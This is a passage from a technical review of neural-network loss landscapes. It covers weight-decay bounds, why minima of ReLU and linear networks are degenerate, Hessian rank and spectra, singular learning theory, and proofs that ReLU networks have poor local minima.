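One reviewer came close to this point, asking in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) whether $U$ might be "a trivial set which doesn't contain any minimizers". The same reviewer withdrew an objection to a step in the proof after Milne's reply and raised the score, but still wanted to know whether Lemma 4 "ever kicks in" and for which problems $\lambda$ would have to be that large. The scaling argument answers both questions, but none of the reviews contains it. According to the meta-review, the paper's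 main attraction was that it analyses realistic networks, which are deep and nonlinear. That is still a fair reason to value the second-derivative bound, though not the statement about minima.

The calculation does not determine whether the non-zero minima of real ReLU networks are degenerate, or whether they are good or poor. Those questions require other methods, such as the analysis of wide two-layer networks in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025).

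### A regression that learns nothing

Milne tested whether training enters $U$ on a small regression problem. The target was $f(x)=x/4$, with 100 inputs drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]$. The network had two hidden ReLU units and no ReLU on the output, $\lambda$ was $0.4$, and the learning rate was $0.1$. Over 1,000 random starting points, an average of 87.2% of the total decrease in the regularized loss happened after the run entered $U$ (standard deviation 22.3 percentage points).

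This looks like good support for the theorem until one works out where the runs were going. Let the hidden units have input weights $u_1,u_2$ and output weights $v_1,v_2$. The output on input $x$ is at most $|x|(|u_1v_1|+|u_2v_2|)$ in size, and hence at most $\frac12|x|\,\|W\|^2$. Expanding the square in the loss,

$$\ell_\lambda(W)\ \ge\ \ell(0)-\frac1N\sum_i\frac{x_i}{4}\,y(x_i,W)+0.2\,\|W\|^2\ \ge\ \ell(0)+(0.2-0.125)\|W\|^2 .$$

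The zero network is therefore the unique global minimum for any inputs between $-1$ and $1$. It is also the only local minimum, by the scaling equation. At any other local minimum, both layers would have the same squared norm $c^2>0$ with $0.4\,c^2\le0.25\,c^2$, which is impossible.

With one hidden layer, $U$ is the set where the training error is below $\lambda^2/8=0.02$. The zero network has an error of about $0.0104$, so it lies well inside $U$ and Lemma 4 applies. After a run enters $U$, the training error can account for at most about $0.01$ of any further decrease in the loss. Most of the remaining loss is the penalty, which is $0.2$ for weights with $\|W\|^2=1$, so the decrease in the experiment comes mainly from weight decay driving the weights to zero.

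Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape*, derived all global minima of two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional input and weight decay. Their formula treats positive and negative inputs separately, and on each side the network learns something only if the sum of input times target exceeds the penalty coefficient in absolute value. In their normalization, which doesn't divide by the number of examples, Milne's coefficient is $100\times0.4=40$, while each sum is about $4.2$. So for the network to learn anything, $\lambda$ would have to be below roughly $0.042$, about a tenth of the value in the experiment.

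A weaker penalty doesn't bring a useful minimum into $U$, though. For evenly spread inputs and $\lambda<1/24$, the same formula gives the optimal output $(\frac14-6\lambda)x$. Points in $U$ must have training error below $\lambda^2/8$, but the optimum's training error is $6\lambda^2$, which is 48 times that limit however small $\lambda$ is.

### Curvature along the path of training

For larger networks, Milne found it hard to meet the condition for $U$ while keeping good test performance. The scaling inequality predicts this, because any run that converges to a non-zero local minimum must finish outside $U$. The remaining experiments therefore measure instead whether the loss curves upward in the direction gradient descent is moving.

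Suppose the weights follow the negative gradient $-g$ continuously in time. The second time derivative of the loss is then $2g^{\top}\nabla^2\ell_\lambda\,g$. This can be computed with two backward passes through the network, without computing the full Hessian. Dividing it by $\|g\|^2$ gives twice the curvature along the gradient. If this ratio stays above some constant $C$, then $\|g\|^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-Ct}$.

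Milne measured it by training image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent and cross-entropy loss. Milne trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, 100 times on the MNIST digits, and ResNet22, a residual network, 20 times each on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The last column of the table gives the share of the total loss decrease that came after the curvature along the gradient became positive and stayed positive. The curvature column gives the 10th percentile of the normalized second derivative during that phase. Milne used this percentile because the minimum was too noisy.

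| Data | Test accuracy (%) | Normalized second derivative | Share of loss decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.32 ± 1.00 | 21.19 ± 2.12 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR10 | 84.93 ± 0.35 | 8.82 ± 2.80 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| CIFAR100 | 54.01 ± 0.53 | 11.80 ± 0.27 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

On CIFAR10 the curvature was positive along the whole path in every run, and on CIFAR100 in all but one. On the digits it became positive only after some training. Milne suspects the difference is due to batch normalization, which standardizes the inputs to each layer and which only the ResNets used.

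The mechanism behind the theorem can't explain these numbers, because nearly all of the upward curvature comes from the unregularized loss. The weight-decay coefficients were $5\times10^{-4}$ for MNIST, $10^{-6}$ for CIFAR10 and $10^{-7}$ for CIFAR100, so the penalty contributes at most $0.001$ to a second derivative of 9 or more.

Positive curvature along the path also doesn't make the Hessian positive definite, as two of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out. The two-weight loss without weight decay is an example. Gradient descent from $(2,2)$ moves straight down the diagonal to $(1,1)$, by symmetry. At a point $(s,s)$ the curvature along the diagonal is $3s^2-1$, which falls from 11 at the start to 2 at the end. The curvature across the diagonal is $1-s^2$, which is $-3$ at the start and stays negative until the path reaches the minimum. Someone who measured curvature only along the gradient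 would think the surface was convex. One of the reviewers added that researchers who computed the whole Hessian after training had often found a few negative eigenvalues, and suggested doing the same here for a sufficiently small network.

Later work supports the observation itself. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, cite measurements of upward curvature along the gradient in vision and language models. They also took a bound on the loss from convex optimization theory, fitted its constants to the first half of a training run and predicted the second half. For ResNet18 on ImageNet and a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights, the predictions matched the observed losses with an $R^2$ of at least $0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match. The fitted constants no longer represent the distances and gradients in the original bound, so the match is better evidence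 that loss curves look like those of convex problems than it is evidence about the loss surface.

Bu and colleagues also summarize studies of the whole Hessian, which found that many large negative eigenvalues at the start of training shrink quickly toward zero and leave the positive ones dominant. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise reports only slight local non-convexity throughout training. But it calls a single convex basin a doubtful explanation, because earlier experiments found that the loss can rise steeply along the straight line from the weights early in a run to the final weights.

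## The view that minima are degenerate by nature

Without weight decay, no minimum of a ReLU network with a hidden layer is isolated. The rescaling that makes the minima of deep linear networks degenerate also works for a single ReLU unit. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) by a number $c>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so every local minimum lies on a curve of equally good ones. If the unit's weights and bias are all zero, rescaling changes nothing, but the unit then outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can change freely.

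This holds for any data, depth, width and loss function, even at minima on the boundaries between activation patterns, where the Hessian does not exist. Getting a positive definite Hessian therefore requires changing the problem, for instance by adding a penalty or fixing some of the weights.

### Flat directions from symmetry

Where the Hessian exists, the tangent to the curve is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Every point on the curve is a critical point, so the gradient stays at zero along it. The gradient's rate of change along the curve is the Hessian times the tangent, so this product is also zero. The tangent consists of the unit's incoming weights and bias, together with the negatives of its outgoing weights. The tangents for different units are linearly independent if every hidden unit has a path of non-zero weights to the output. A network with 1,000 such units then has at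 least 1,000 flat directions.

The argument works only at critical points. The two-weight loss $\frac12(1-vw)^2$ is constant along the curve $vw=4$, yet its Hessian at $(2,2)$ has no zero eigenvalue. Because the curve bends, the loss can have a nonzero second derivative along the tangent line wherever the gradient isn't zero.

Linear networks have far more symmetry. Between two layers one can insert any invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse, since $(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)=W_2W_1$. A hidden layer of width $k$ gives $k^2$ ways to do this. Take two $2\times2$ layers that have to reproduce their input, with the two unit vectors as training inputs, so that the loss is $\frac12\|W_2W_1-I\|^2$. There are 8 weights. The global minima are the pairs with $W_2=W_1^{-1}$, and since $W_1$ can be any invertible matrix, they form a 4-dimensional set. At $W_1=W_2=I$, changing the layers to $I+A$ and $I+B$ gives

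$$L=\tfrac12\|A+B+BA\|^2\approx\tfrac12\|A+B\|^2 .$$

The four directions with $B=-A$ are flat, and the four with $B=A$ have eigenvalue 2. With a ReLU between the layers, the only remaining continuous symmetry is the rescaling of individual units, which guarantees two flat directions instead of four.

This argument doesn't show that minima are degenerate for a smooth activation such as tanh. Swapping two hidden units, or flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of one, still preserves the network's function, but these changes move the weights to distant points instead of along a curve.

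### Counting the training data

A second argument works for any smooth activation, provided the network has more weights than the data can constrain. Let there be $P$ weights, $N$ examples and $K$ outputs, and let $J_i$ be the $K\times P$ matrix of derivatives of the outputs on example $i$. With errors $e_{ik}$, the Hessian of the squared loss is

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^{\top}J_i+\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{k=1}^K e_{ik}\,\nabla^2 f_k(x_i,W).$$

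At zero training loss the second sum vanishes. The first sum has $NK$ terms, each an outer product of gradients, so its rank is at most $NK$, and at least $P-NK$ eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero.

A network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs has $784{,}000+1{,}000+10{,}000+10=795{,}010$ weights and biases. If it fits every target exactly on the 60,000 MNIST training images, its Hessian is a sum of 600,000 outer products, one for each output on each image, and so has at least 195,010 zero eigenvalues. With ReLUs, the 1,000 rescaling directions do not add to this number, because they leave the outputs unchanged and so already lie in the null space.

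Minima of nonlinear networks need not be degenerate, as a network with one hidden unit and output $v\tanh(wx)$ shows. With one training example, the exact solutions form a curve and are therefore degenerate, even though tanh has no rescaling symmetry. With two examples, at inputs 1 and 2, and targets produced by $v=w=1$, the Hessian at $(1,1)$ has eigenvalues of about 1.65 and 0.053, so this point is a non-degenerate global minimum without regularization. If a ReLU replaces tanh and the targets are 1 and 2, the eigenvalues at $(1,1)$ are 10 and 0. Minima are always degenerate for ReLU networks, but for smooth activations it depends on how the number of weights compares with the amount of data and on whether the network has more hidden units than it needs.

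Spare units cause degeneracy even when the data are unlimited. One can replace a unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and divide the outgoing weights between them in any proportion, without changing the network's output. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that if a network has more units than it needs to fit its targets, this copying turns a single global minimum into a connected manifold of global minima.

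Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, proved that if gradient descent brings an overparameterized network to zero squared loss, the Hessian there has at least one zero eigenvalue. They also looked for the flat valley experimentally. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly, then added random noise to the weights after every 100 further passes through the data. In each layer, the standard deviation of the noise was a quarter of that of the weights. Each time, the training loss returned to its former level, but the weights did not. Their norm kept growing, and so did the test loss. We would expect this if gradient descent corrects only the part of the noise that raises the training loss.

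The experiment used cross-entropy, however, and with that loss the counting argument is no longer justified. Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019) note in *Theory III* that losses of this exponential type approach zero only as the weights become infinitely large. A network that classifies all its training data correctly can always lower the loss by scaling up its last layer, so there is no finite minimum at zero loss. Poggio and colleagues therefore call the Hessian "almost degenerate" in this case and describe the valley as sloping gently downward. But as the predictions become more certain, the first sum in the Hessian shrinks along with the errors in the second, so the rank of the first sum no longer determines which eigenvalues are relatively small.

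### The dimension of the set of minima

The count gives only a minimum number of flat directions, and a flat direction need not lead to other minima. For example, $x^2+y^4$ has a flat direction at the origin, which is its only minimum. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, resolved both problems for almost all data. The theorem assumes a smooth activation, the squared loss, distinct inputs and more weights than training outputs ($P>NK$). After an arbitrarily small change to the targets, if one is needed, the set of weights with zero loss is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension $P-NK$.

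The proof treats the $NK$ errors as a map from weight space to $\mathbb{R}^{NK}$. A value is regular if the gradients of the $NK$ components are linearly independent wherever the map attains it. By Sard's theorem, almost every value is regular. If zero is not, an arbitrarily small shift of the targets makes it regular. Setting all the errors to zero then imposes $NK$ independent conditions on the $P$ weights, so the weights that satisfy them form a surface of dimension $P-NK$. At every point of this surface, the Hessian has exactly $NK$ positive eigenvalues and $P-NK$ zero eigenvalues.

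The small change to the targets can alter the set of weights that fit the data exactly. The ReLU network with inputs 1 and 2 fits the targets 1 and 2 along the whole curve $vw=1$ with $w>0$, although it has two weights and two conditions. If the second target becomes 2.01, no weights fit both targets exactly.

To guarantee that solutions exist, Cooper assumes that the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. The activation must also be zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones, like a ReLU with its corner smoothed. Under these assumptions, Cooper constructs an exact fit. The network with 1,000 hidden units is far too narrow for this guarantee on 60,000 images. If a smoothed version of it does reach zero loss, its solutions generically form a surface of dimension 195,010. In a follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*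 (2020), Cooper expects solutions to exist even when the last hidden layer has far fewer units than there are training examples, but has no proof.

### The rank of the Hessian

Counting examples ignores the structure of the network, and this makes it a crude tool. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, analysed the two sums in the Hessian separately. For a deep linear network whose weight matrices all have the largest rank their shapes allow, the first sum has rank exactly

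$$q\,(r+K-q),$$

where $r$ is the number of dimensions the inputs span and $q$ is the smallest of $r$, $K$ and the hidden widths. This is the dimension of the set of $K\times r$ matrices of rank $q$. In other words, it is the number of independent ways in which the network can change the linear map it computes.

For the two $2\times2$ layers, the formula gives $2(2+2-2)=4$, which matches the four positive eigenvalues. A linear network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs has 794,000 weights without biases. If the images span all 784 dimensions, the formula gives a rank of 7,840, and more training data don't change it. Because this network has no bottleneck, the second sum is zero at every global minimum, even when the errors are not zero. Over 99% of the Hessian's eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero there.

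For nonlinear networks, Singh and colleagues could prove much less. Their theorem covers one hidden layer of ReLUs or leaky ReLUs and assumes that the examples that activate a unit span as many dimensions as the whole data set. With $M$ units that are active on at least some inputs, the rank of the first sum is at most

$$M(r+K-1).$$

Singh and colleagues extend the bound to the full Hessian at convergence, where the errors vanish. For the ReLU network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs, the bound allows a rank of up to 793,000, so only 1,000 eigenvalues are guaranteed to be zero. These correspond to the rescaling directions. If the inputs span fewer than 784 dimensions, as when some pixels are black in every image, each missing dimension adds another 1,000 zeros, because the weights attached to it have no effect. Moving in any of these directions leaves the outputs on the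 training data unchanged, so the zeros remain at minima with positive loss. Singh and colleagues call the bound pessimistic, but unlike the bound based on the number of examples, it does not require overparameterization.

### Why the Laplace approximation fails

Degenerate minima matter in statistics because a standard calculation divides by the determinant of the Hessian. In Bayesian statistics one starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the data. To judge a model, one needs the total probability it assigns to the data, which is an integral over all weights. Suppose that a network with weights $w_0$, the "true parameter", generated the data, and let $K(w)$ now stand for the amount by which the average loss at $w$ exceeds the loss at $w_0$. With $n$ examples, the integral is roughly that of $e^{-nK(w)}$. The Laplace approximation replaces $K$ by its quadratic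 part and obtains

$$\Big(\frac{2\pi}{n}\Big)^{P/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det H}} .$$

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues use the rescaling direction to prove that for ReLU networks, $\det H=0$ at every true parameter with at least one non-zero weight or bias at a hidden unit. The Laplace approximation is then infinite, although the actual integral is finite. For the two $2\times2$ layers, the integral over a bounded region near a minimum shrinks like $n^{-2}$, whereas the approximation gives $n^{-4}$ times an infinite factor. According to Murfet and colleagues, the same error undermines the usual Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model with $P$ weights by $\frac P2\log n$, as well as measures of flatness based on the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

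They also compared the predictions of several approximate Bayesian methods on small networks, fitting the test error by a constant divided by $n$. In one setting, sampling the weights of the last layer gave a constant of 6.4, while the Laplace approximation for that layer gave 2,155. For the last two layers, sampling gave 9.7 and the Laplace approximation broke down numerically. Only the breakdown is relevant to the argument, because with the earlier layers fixed, the output is linear in the last layer's weights. The exact posterior is therefore Gaussian, and a correct Laplace approximation should nearly match the sampling, so the gap between 6.4 and 2,155 must have some other cause. The algebraic proof is much better evidence than this experiment.

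### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the Hessian with a measure of volume. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of the set of weights near a minimum $w_0$ with $K(w)<t$. As $t$ shrinks, $V(t)$ behaves like $t^{\lambda}$, possibly times a power of $\log(1/t)$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold.

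At a non-degenerate minimum, the set is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to $\sqrt t$, so $\lambda=P/2$. If $P'$ directions curve upward quadratically and the loss is exactly constant in the others, $\lambda=P'/2$. Twice the coefficient thus acts as an effective number of weights. For the two $2\times2$ layers it is 4 out of 8. But $\lambda$ also registers differences that the Hessian misses:

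| Loss near the origin | Hessian eigenvalues | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2+y^2$ | 2, 2 | 1 |
| $x^2+y^4$ | 2, 0 | 3/4 |
| $x^2$ | 2, 0 | 1/2 |
| $x^2y^2$ | 0, 0 | 1/2 |

The second and third losses have the same Hessian, but a randomly chosen point is more likely to have low loss under the third. The last row gives, up to a constant factor, the loss of the two-weight network with target 0, whose minima form the two coordinate axes. The Hessian of this loss is zero at the origin, where the axes cross, but the loss still constrains the weights. In general, $\lambda$ lies between half the rank of the Hessian and half the number of weights.

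Watanabe proved that the expected error of Bayesian prediction is approximately $\lambda/n$, and that the correct penalty for a model's complexity is $\lambda\log n$. In this theory, degeneracy is an advantage because a large network can behave like a model with few weights. But the result applies to predictions averaged over the posterior distribution, not to the single set of weights that gradient descent finds.

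Estimating $\lambda$ is difficult. Murfet and colleagues tried to estimate it for a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 weights, on targets generated by three, four or five units. Their estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 respectively, which fits the theory's prediction that more complicated targets leave less degeneracy. A non-degenerate model with 21 weights would have $\lambda = 21/2 = 10.5$. They note that for five units the true parameters form a 5-dimensional surface, so $\lambda$ would be $16/2=8$ if the loss were quadratic in the remaining 16 directions. Their estimate is much lower, so they conclude that the loss is not quadratic in those directions.

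A direct calculation contradicts this conclusion. The five hidden units switch on along five different lines in the input square. Each unit therefore contributes three independent derivatives of the output, and the output bias contributes one, so the Hessian has rank 16. The loss is quadratic in all 16 directions, and $\lambda$ is 8. The low estimates probably come from the sampling. At the high temperatures used, the 1,000 examples carried about as much weight as 100 would at the normal temperature, which is too little to keep the samples near the true parameters, where the definition of $\lambda$ applies.

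### Measured spectra

Experiments had suggested widespread degeneracy before most of these theorems existed. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, reviews the measurements that Sagun and co-authors published in 2016 and 2018. They trained small networks, for which they could compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian, on MNIST and on clusters of normally distributed points. Most eigenvalues lay in a bulk near zero, and a few large ones lay outside it, roughly one per class. Sagun and co-authors attributed part of the bulk to the bound on the Hessian's rank that comes from counting examples.

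Arjevani objects that the bulk persists when the examples far outnumber the weights, and even when one averages over the whole data distribution, where the counting bound is vacuous. Arjevani proposes instead that a trained network lies close to a more symmetric configuration, usually of a slightly modified network or data set, whose Hessian has many exact zeros and many repeated eigenvalues. Moving back to the original problem splits the repeated eigenvalues into clusters. For 15 normally distributed classes, only 29 eigenvalues stay away from zero at the symmetric configuration, and a group of 14 equal ones splits into 14 separate large ones. These symmetries of the Hessian are generally not symmetries of the weights, so the rescaling argument doesn't account for them.

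Hessian eigenvalues in the bulk near zero need not be exactly zero. In a regression problem, Arjevani found clusters of eigenvalues that were close to zero but positive. Singh and colleagues found many tiny non-zero eigenvalues in tanh and ReLU networks where the corresponding linear network had exact zeros. For a linear network at initialization with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, and 10 outputs, their formula gives a Hessian rank of 1,440 for 2,720 weights. In a ReLU network with the same hidden layers, keeping only as many eigenvalues as the linear formula predicts reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. The remaining eigenvalues are negligible for most practical purposes, but a theorem that requires a positive definite Hessian applies only if they are all positive.

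The tanh network with two weights shows how a measurement could make a nondegenerate minimum look degenerate. When the targets are produced by $v=1$ and $w=0.1$ instead of $v=w=1$, the activation is almost linear over the range of the data, and the Hessian's eigenvalues at this minimum are about 4.7 and 0.000003. The minimum is isolated and its Hessian is positive definite, but the larger eigenvalue is about 1.5 million times the smaller one.

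That is about the limit of the most detailed measurement on a language model so far. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with 168 million weights that they had trained on 3 billion tokens (word fragments). Its Hessian is too large to store, but multiplying it by a vector takes little compute. The Lanczos method starts from a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by the Hessian, and extracts a small matrix whose eigenvalues summarize the full spectrum. With $m$ steps it resolves eigenvalues down to roughly $1/m^2$ of the largest, and they used 1,200 steps.

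Meterez and colleagues found no sharp drop to zero in the eigenvalues. The runs with small and medium batches had a group of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. After that the eigenvalues declined as a power law, with the $i$-th proportional to about $i^{-0.65}$ for the Hessian and $i^{-0.96}$ for its first sum alone. Granziol and Juarev (2026) write in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* that Tang and colleagues reported power-law spectra in 2025 for convolutional networks and for language models with fewer than a billion weights. The number of outer products doesn't force any eigenvalues to be zero here either, because Meterez and colleagues computed the Hessian on 10 million tokens with 8,192 outputs each, which allows about 82 billion outer products for 168 million weights.

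*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the older pattern in a small GPT-style model trained on a letter-shifting task with Shakespeare's text. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues were near zero, and the largest was about 217. Some were negative even at the end of training, so the model was not at a minimum and the theorems about minima don't strictly apply to it.

Granziol and Juarev studied a much larger model, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, and found very large negative eigenvalues. They call the result only indicative. They used 10 Lanczos steps, which by the same rule resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest, and they measured the loss on a public text collection without knowing what data OpenAI had trained the model on. They also show how numerical precision limits such work. Their method estimates each Hessian–vector product from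 the difference between two gradients, with a typical error of about $10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-2}$ in the 16-bit format common in training. On a model with 160 million weights, even the large isolated eigenvalues disappeared into the bulk when the step between the two gradients was too small or too large.

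## Poor local minima in real ReLU networks

Flat directions don't determine whether a minimum is poor. Kawaguchi extended the result that deep linear networks have no poor minima to ReLU networks by averaging over random activations, but the result doesn't hold for real ReLU networks. A network with two hidden ReLU units can have a poor minimum on just three data points, and several theorems extend this example to nearly all data.

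### What averaging removes

Kawaguchi's Corollary 3.2 keeps parts of two of the seven spin-glass assumptions: equal activation probability $\rho$ for every path (A1p-m) and activation that is independent of the inputs and the weights (A5u-m). Write $Z$ for the random on/off states of the paths and $\hat Y$ for the network's output, which includes a constant factor $q$. The corollary concerns the loss

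$$\tfrac12\big\|\mathbb{E}_Z[\hat Y(W,X)-Y]\big\|^2 .$$

Averaging multiplies every path by $\rho$. With $q=1/\rho$, the expected output is exactly $W_{H+1}\cdots W_1X$. The loss is therefore that of a deep linear network, and all four conclusions of Kawaguchi's theorem hold under the same conditions on the data.

In a real ReLU network, however, the weights and the network's input determine which units are on, because a unit is on exactly when its input is positive. Suppose a unit's input $x$ has a standard normal distribution over the data. The unit is on half the time, in agreement with A1p-m for $\rho=\frac12$. If its state were independent of $x$, its average output would be half the average of $x$, which is 0. But its actual average output is about 0.40, because it passes on the positive values and blocks the negative ones.

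The position of the average also matters. Kawaguchi averages the output first and then squares the error. The expected squared error of the random network is larger by the variance of its output:

$$\mathbb{E}_Z(\hat y-y)^2=(\mathbb{E}_Z\hat y-y)^2+\operatorname{Var}_Z(\hat y).$$

For a single path with weights $w$ and $v$, input 1, target 1 and $\rho=\frac12$, setting $vw=1$ gives an output of 2 if the path is active and 0 if it isn't. Both outputs miss the target by 1, but their average equals it, so the loss computed from the average output is zero. The expected loss, which includes the variance, is $\frac12[(1-vw)^2+(vw)^2]$, which is smallest at $vw=\frac12$.

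The averaged loss thus does not include the activation function, and neither did the loss of the spin-glass model. Kawaguchi acknowledges in the conclusion that "our theory does not yet directly apply to the practical situation" and leaves removing the last two assumptions to future work.

### Three points and two hidden units

Consider the training points $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and a network with two hidden ReLU units:

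$$y(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1x+b_1)+v_2\max(0,w_2x+b_2)+c .$$

It can fit the points exactly, since $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|$. With the same weights, the averaged network outputs $x-x=0$ for every input.

One poor minimum has the units $\max(0,x+2)$ and $\max(0,2-x)$, each with output weight $\frac16$, and $c=0$. At the three inputs, the first unit receives 1, 2 and 3 and the second receives 3, 2 and 1. Both are on for every example, so the output is $\frac16(x+2+2-x)=\frac23$. This is the best straight-line fit, because by symmetry that fit has zero slope and its height is the mean of the targets. The errors are $-\frac13$, $\frac23$ and $-\frac13$, whose squares sum to $\frac23$.

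If each incoming weight and bias changes by less than $\frac12$, both units stay on for all three inputs. The predictions still lie on a straight line, and no straight line has a summed squared error below $\frac23$. The point is therefore a local minimum, although the global minimum has zero error.

This minimum is degenerate. The loss near it depends only on the slope $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$ and the intercept $v_1b_1+v_2b_2+c$. The seven weights therefore have to satisfy only two conditions, and the equally good minima form a 5-dimensional surface. Two eigenvalues of the Hessian are about 27.2 and 4.1, and the other five are zero.

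Other activation patterns have their own best fits. When both units are on for the same inputs, the lowest summed squared errors are:

| Inputs for which both units are on | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| Only $1$ | 1/2 |
| $0$ and $1$ | 0 |
| All three | 2/3 |

In the second row, for instance, the network gives the same output $c$ at $-1$ and $0$ and can fit the third point exactly, so the best choice is $c=\frac12$. Some weights inside each region attain these values, so this small network has poor minima with two different losses.

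*Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* proves a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units and a convex loss. Every local minimum inside a region where the activation pattern is fixed has the lowest loss in that region, and these minima form a connected valley, except where the region's boundaries interrupt the valley. The proof replaces the weights with products of incoming and outgoing weights, and the loss is convex in these products within each region. Part of the linear theorem therefore still holds within each region, but poor minima arise because the lowest loss differs between regions.

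### From three points to almost any data

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, proved that the all-on construction works for nearly every data set. Their result covers networks with one output and one hidden layer of at least two units, trained with the squared loss. The activation has slope $s_+>0$ for positive inputs and a different slope $s_-\ge0$ for negative ones, as in ReLUs and leaky ReLUs. If the training inputs are distinct and no linear function with a constant term fits the targets exactly, the network has infinitely many poor local minima with the same loss as the least-squares linear fit.

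Yun and colleagues first give the hidden units biases large enough to keep them all on, as in the three-point example. The harder step is to show that some other setting of the weights has a lower loss. They sort the examples by their linear predictions and look for a cut where the errors on each side don't sum to zero. Two hidden units, one for each side, can then shift the predictions on the two sides in opposite directions.

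For the targets 1, 0 and 2 at the inputs $-1$, 0 and 1, the best line predicts 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with a summed squared error of 1.5. The first prediction is too low by 0.5, and the other two together are too high by 0.5. Raising the first by $\frac18$ and lowering each of the others by $\frac18$ reduces the error to about 1.30. In the symmetric example with targets 1, 0 and 1, the best line predicts the same value at all three inputs, so the points cannot be split into two groups by their predictions. Yun and colleagues handle such cases with a separate and more technical argument.

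The poor minima persist however close the slopes $s_+$ and $s_-$ are, as long as they are different. Take $s_-=1$ and $s_+=1+\epsilon$, so that the activation is almost the identity. On the three symmetric points, the units applied to $x$ and $-x$ add up to $\epsilon|x|$, so an exact fit needs output weights of $1/\epsilon$, which grow without bound as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The straight-line solution stays where it is. At $\epsilon=0$ the network is linear, no exact fit exists, and the straight line is the global minimum.

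*Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* extends the result to networks of any depth with any number of outputs. The hidden layers must be wider than the output layer, and the activation can be almost any piecewise linear function that isn't linear. The loss must be continuously differentiable, with a derivative that is zero only when the prediction equals the target.

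Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training*, give a more general proof that also explains why the linear fit can't be optimal. They allow any continuous activation that has a straight segment and isn't a polynomial. Earlier authors had shown that their minima were poor by constructing better weights by hand, which becomes difficult for complicated activations and deep networks. Christof and Kowalczyk instead use the universal approximation theorem, according to which sums of enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

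The idea is easiest to see for the squared loss. Let one unit in each layer reproduce the best linear fit, and let the remaining units add a small multiple $s$ of some function $\phi$. If $e_i$ are the errors of the linear fit, the loss changes by

$$s\sum_i e_i\,\phi(x_i)$$

plus a term of order $s^2$. Since $s$ can have either sign, the linear fit can be a global minimum only if the sum is zero for every $\phi$ that the remaining units can produce. By the universal approximation theorem, this would force all the errors to be zero. On the three symmetric points, $\phi(x)=\max(0,x)$ gives a sum of $-\frac13$, so adding a small positive multiple of this unit lowers the loss.

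Christof and Kowalczyk prove two results for networks with $m$ weights, $d$ inputs and one output. If every layer has at least two units and every activation has a linear segment with nonzero slope, the poor minima with the loss of the best linear fit form a set of dimension at least $m-d-1$. If some layer's activation has a constant segment, as ReLUs do, the second result holds for any width. All the units in that layer can operate on the constant segment, so the network outputs the best constant, and the poor minima have dimension at least $m-1$. For the network with seven weights, the bounds are 5 and 6. Both are exact, since switching both units off leaves six weights free and fixes only $c=\frac23$.

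These results cover every continuous activation with a straight segment, except those that are straight everywhere, which is the case the linear theory addresses. Christof and Kowalczyk also cite earlier proofs that, for the squared loss on finite data, the loss at such minima can be arbitrarily far above the optimum and a penalty on large weights doesn't remove them in general.

The minima in these constructions differ in their weights but compute the same linear or constant function on the training data. Ibragimov, Jentzen and colleagues (2022), in *On the existence of infinitely many realization functions of non-global local minima*, showed that poor minima can also compute infinitely many different functions. They use the squared error over a whole cube of inputs. On a finite training set the result would be easy, because functions that agree on the data can differ elsewhere. For any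 number $\delta$, they construct a single continuous target function for which every ReLU network with one hidden layer of at least two units has poor minima that compute uncountably many different functions, all with an error more than $\delta$ above the lowest attainable. They prove this only for specially constructed targets, whereas the other theorems cover almost all targets. They also show that the critical points of a network with one input and one hidden unit compute only finitely many different functions if the target is continuous and piecewise polynomial.

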